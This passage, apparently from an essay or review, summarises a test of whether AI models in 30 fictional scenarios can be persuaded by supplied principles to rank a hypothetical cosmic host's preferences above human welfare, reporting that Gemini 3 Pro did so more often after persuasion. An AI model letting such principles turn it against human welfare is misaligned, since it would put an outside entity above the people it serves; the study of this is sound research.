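In *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, the critic went on to test whether present AI models could be persuaded to favour cosmic norms. In 30 fictional scenarios, models ranked three options: human welfare, reducing suffering and following the preferences of a cosmic host. Nearly all the models ranked the host's preferences last, with Google's Gemini the main exception. The critic then gave them a set of principles that assumed a 90 per cent chance that the host exists. Gemini 3 Pro ranked the host first 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent, while the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose by only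 three percentage points. Most of these models therefore show no sign of deferring to a cosmic host by default, though most of the tests had only three runs and a superintelligence might reason quite differently.
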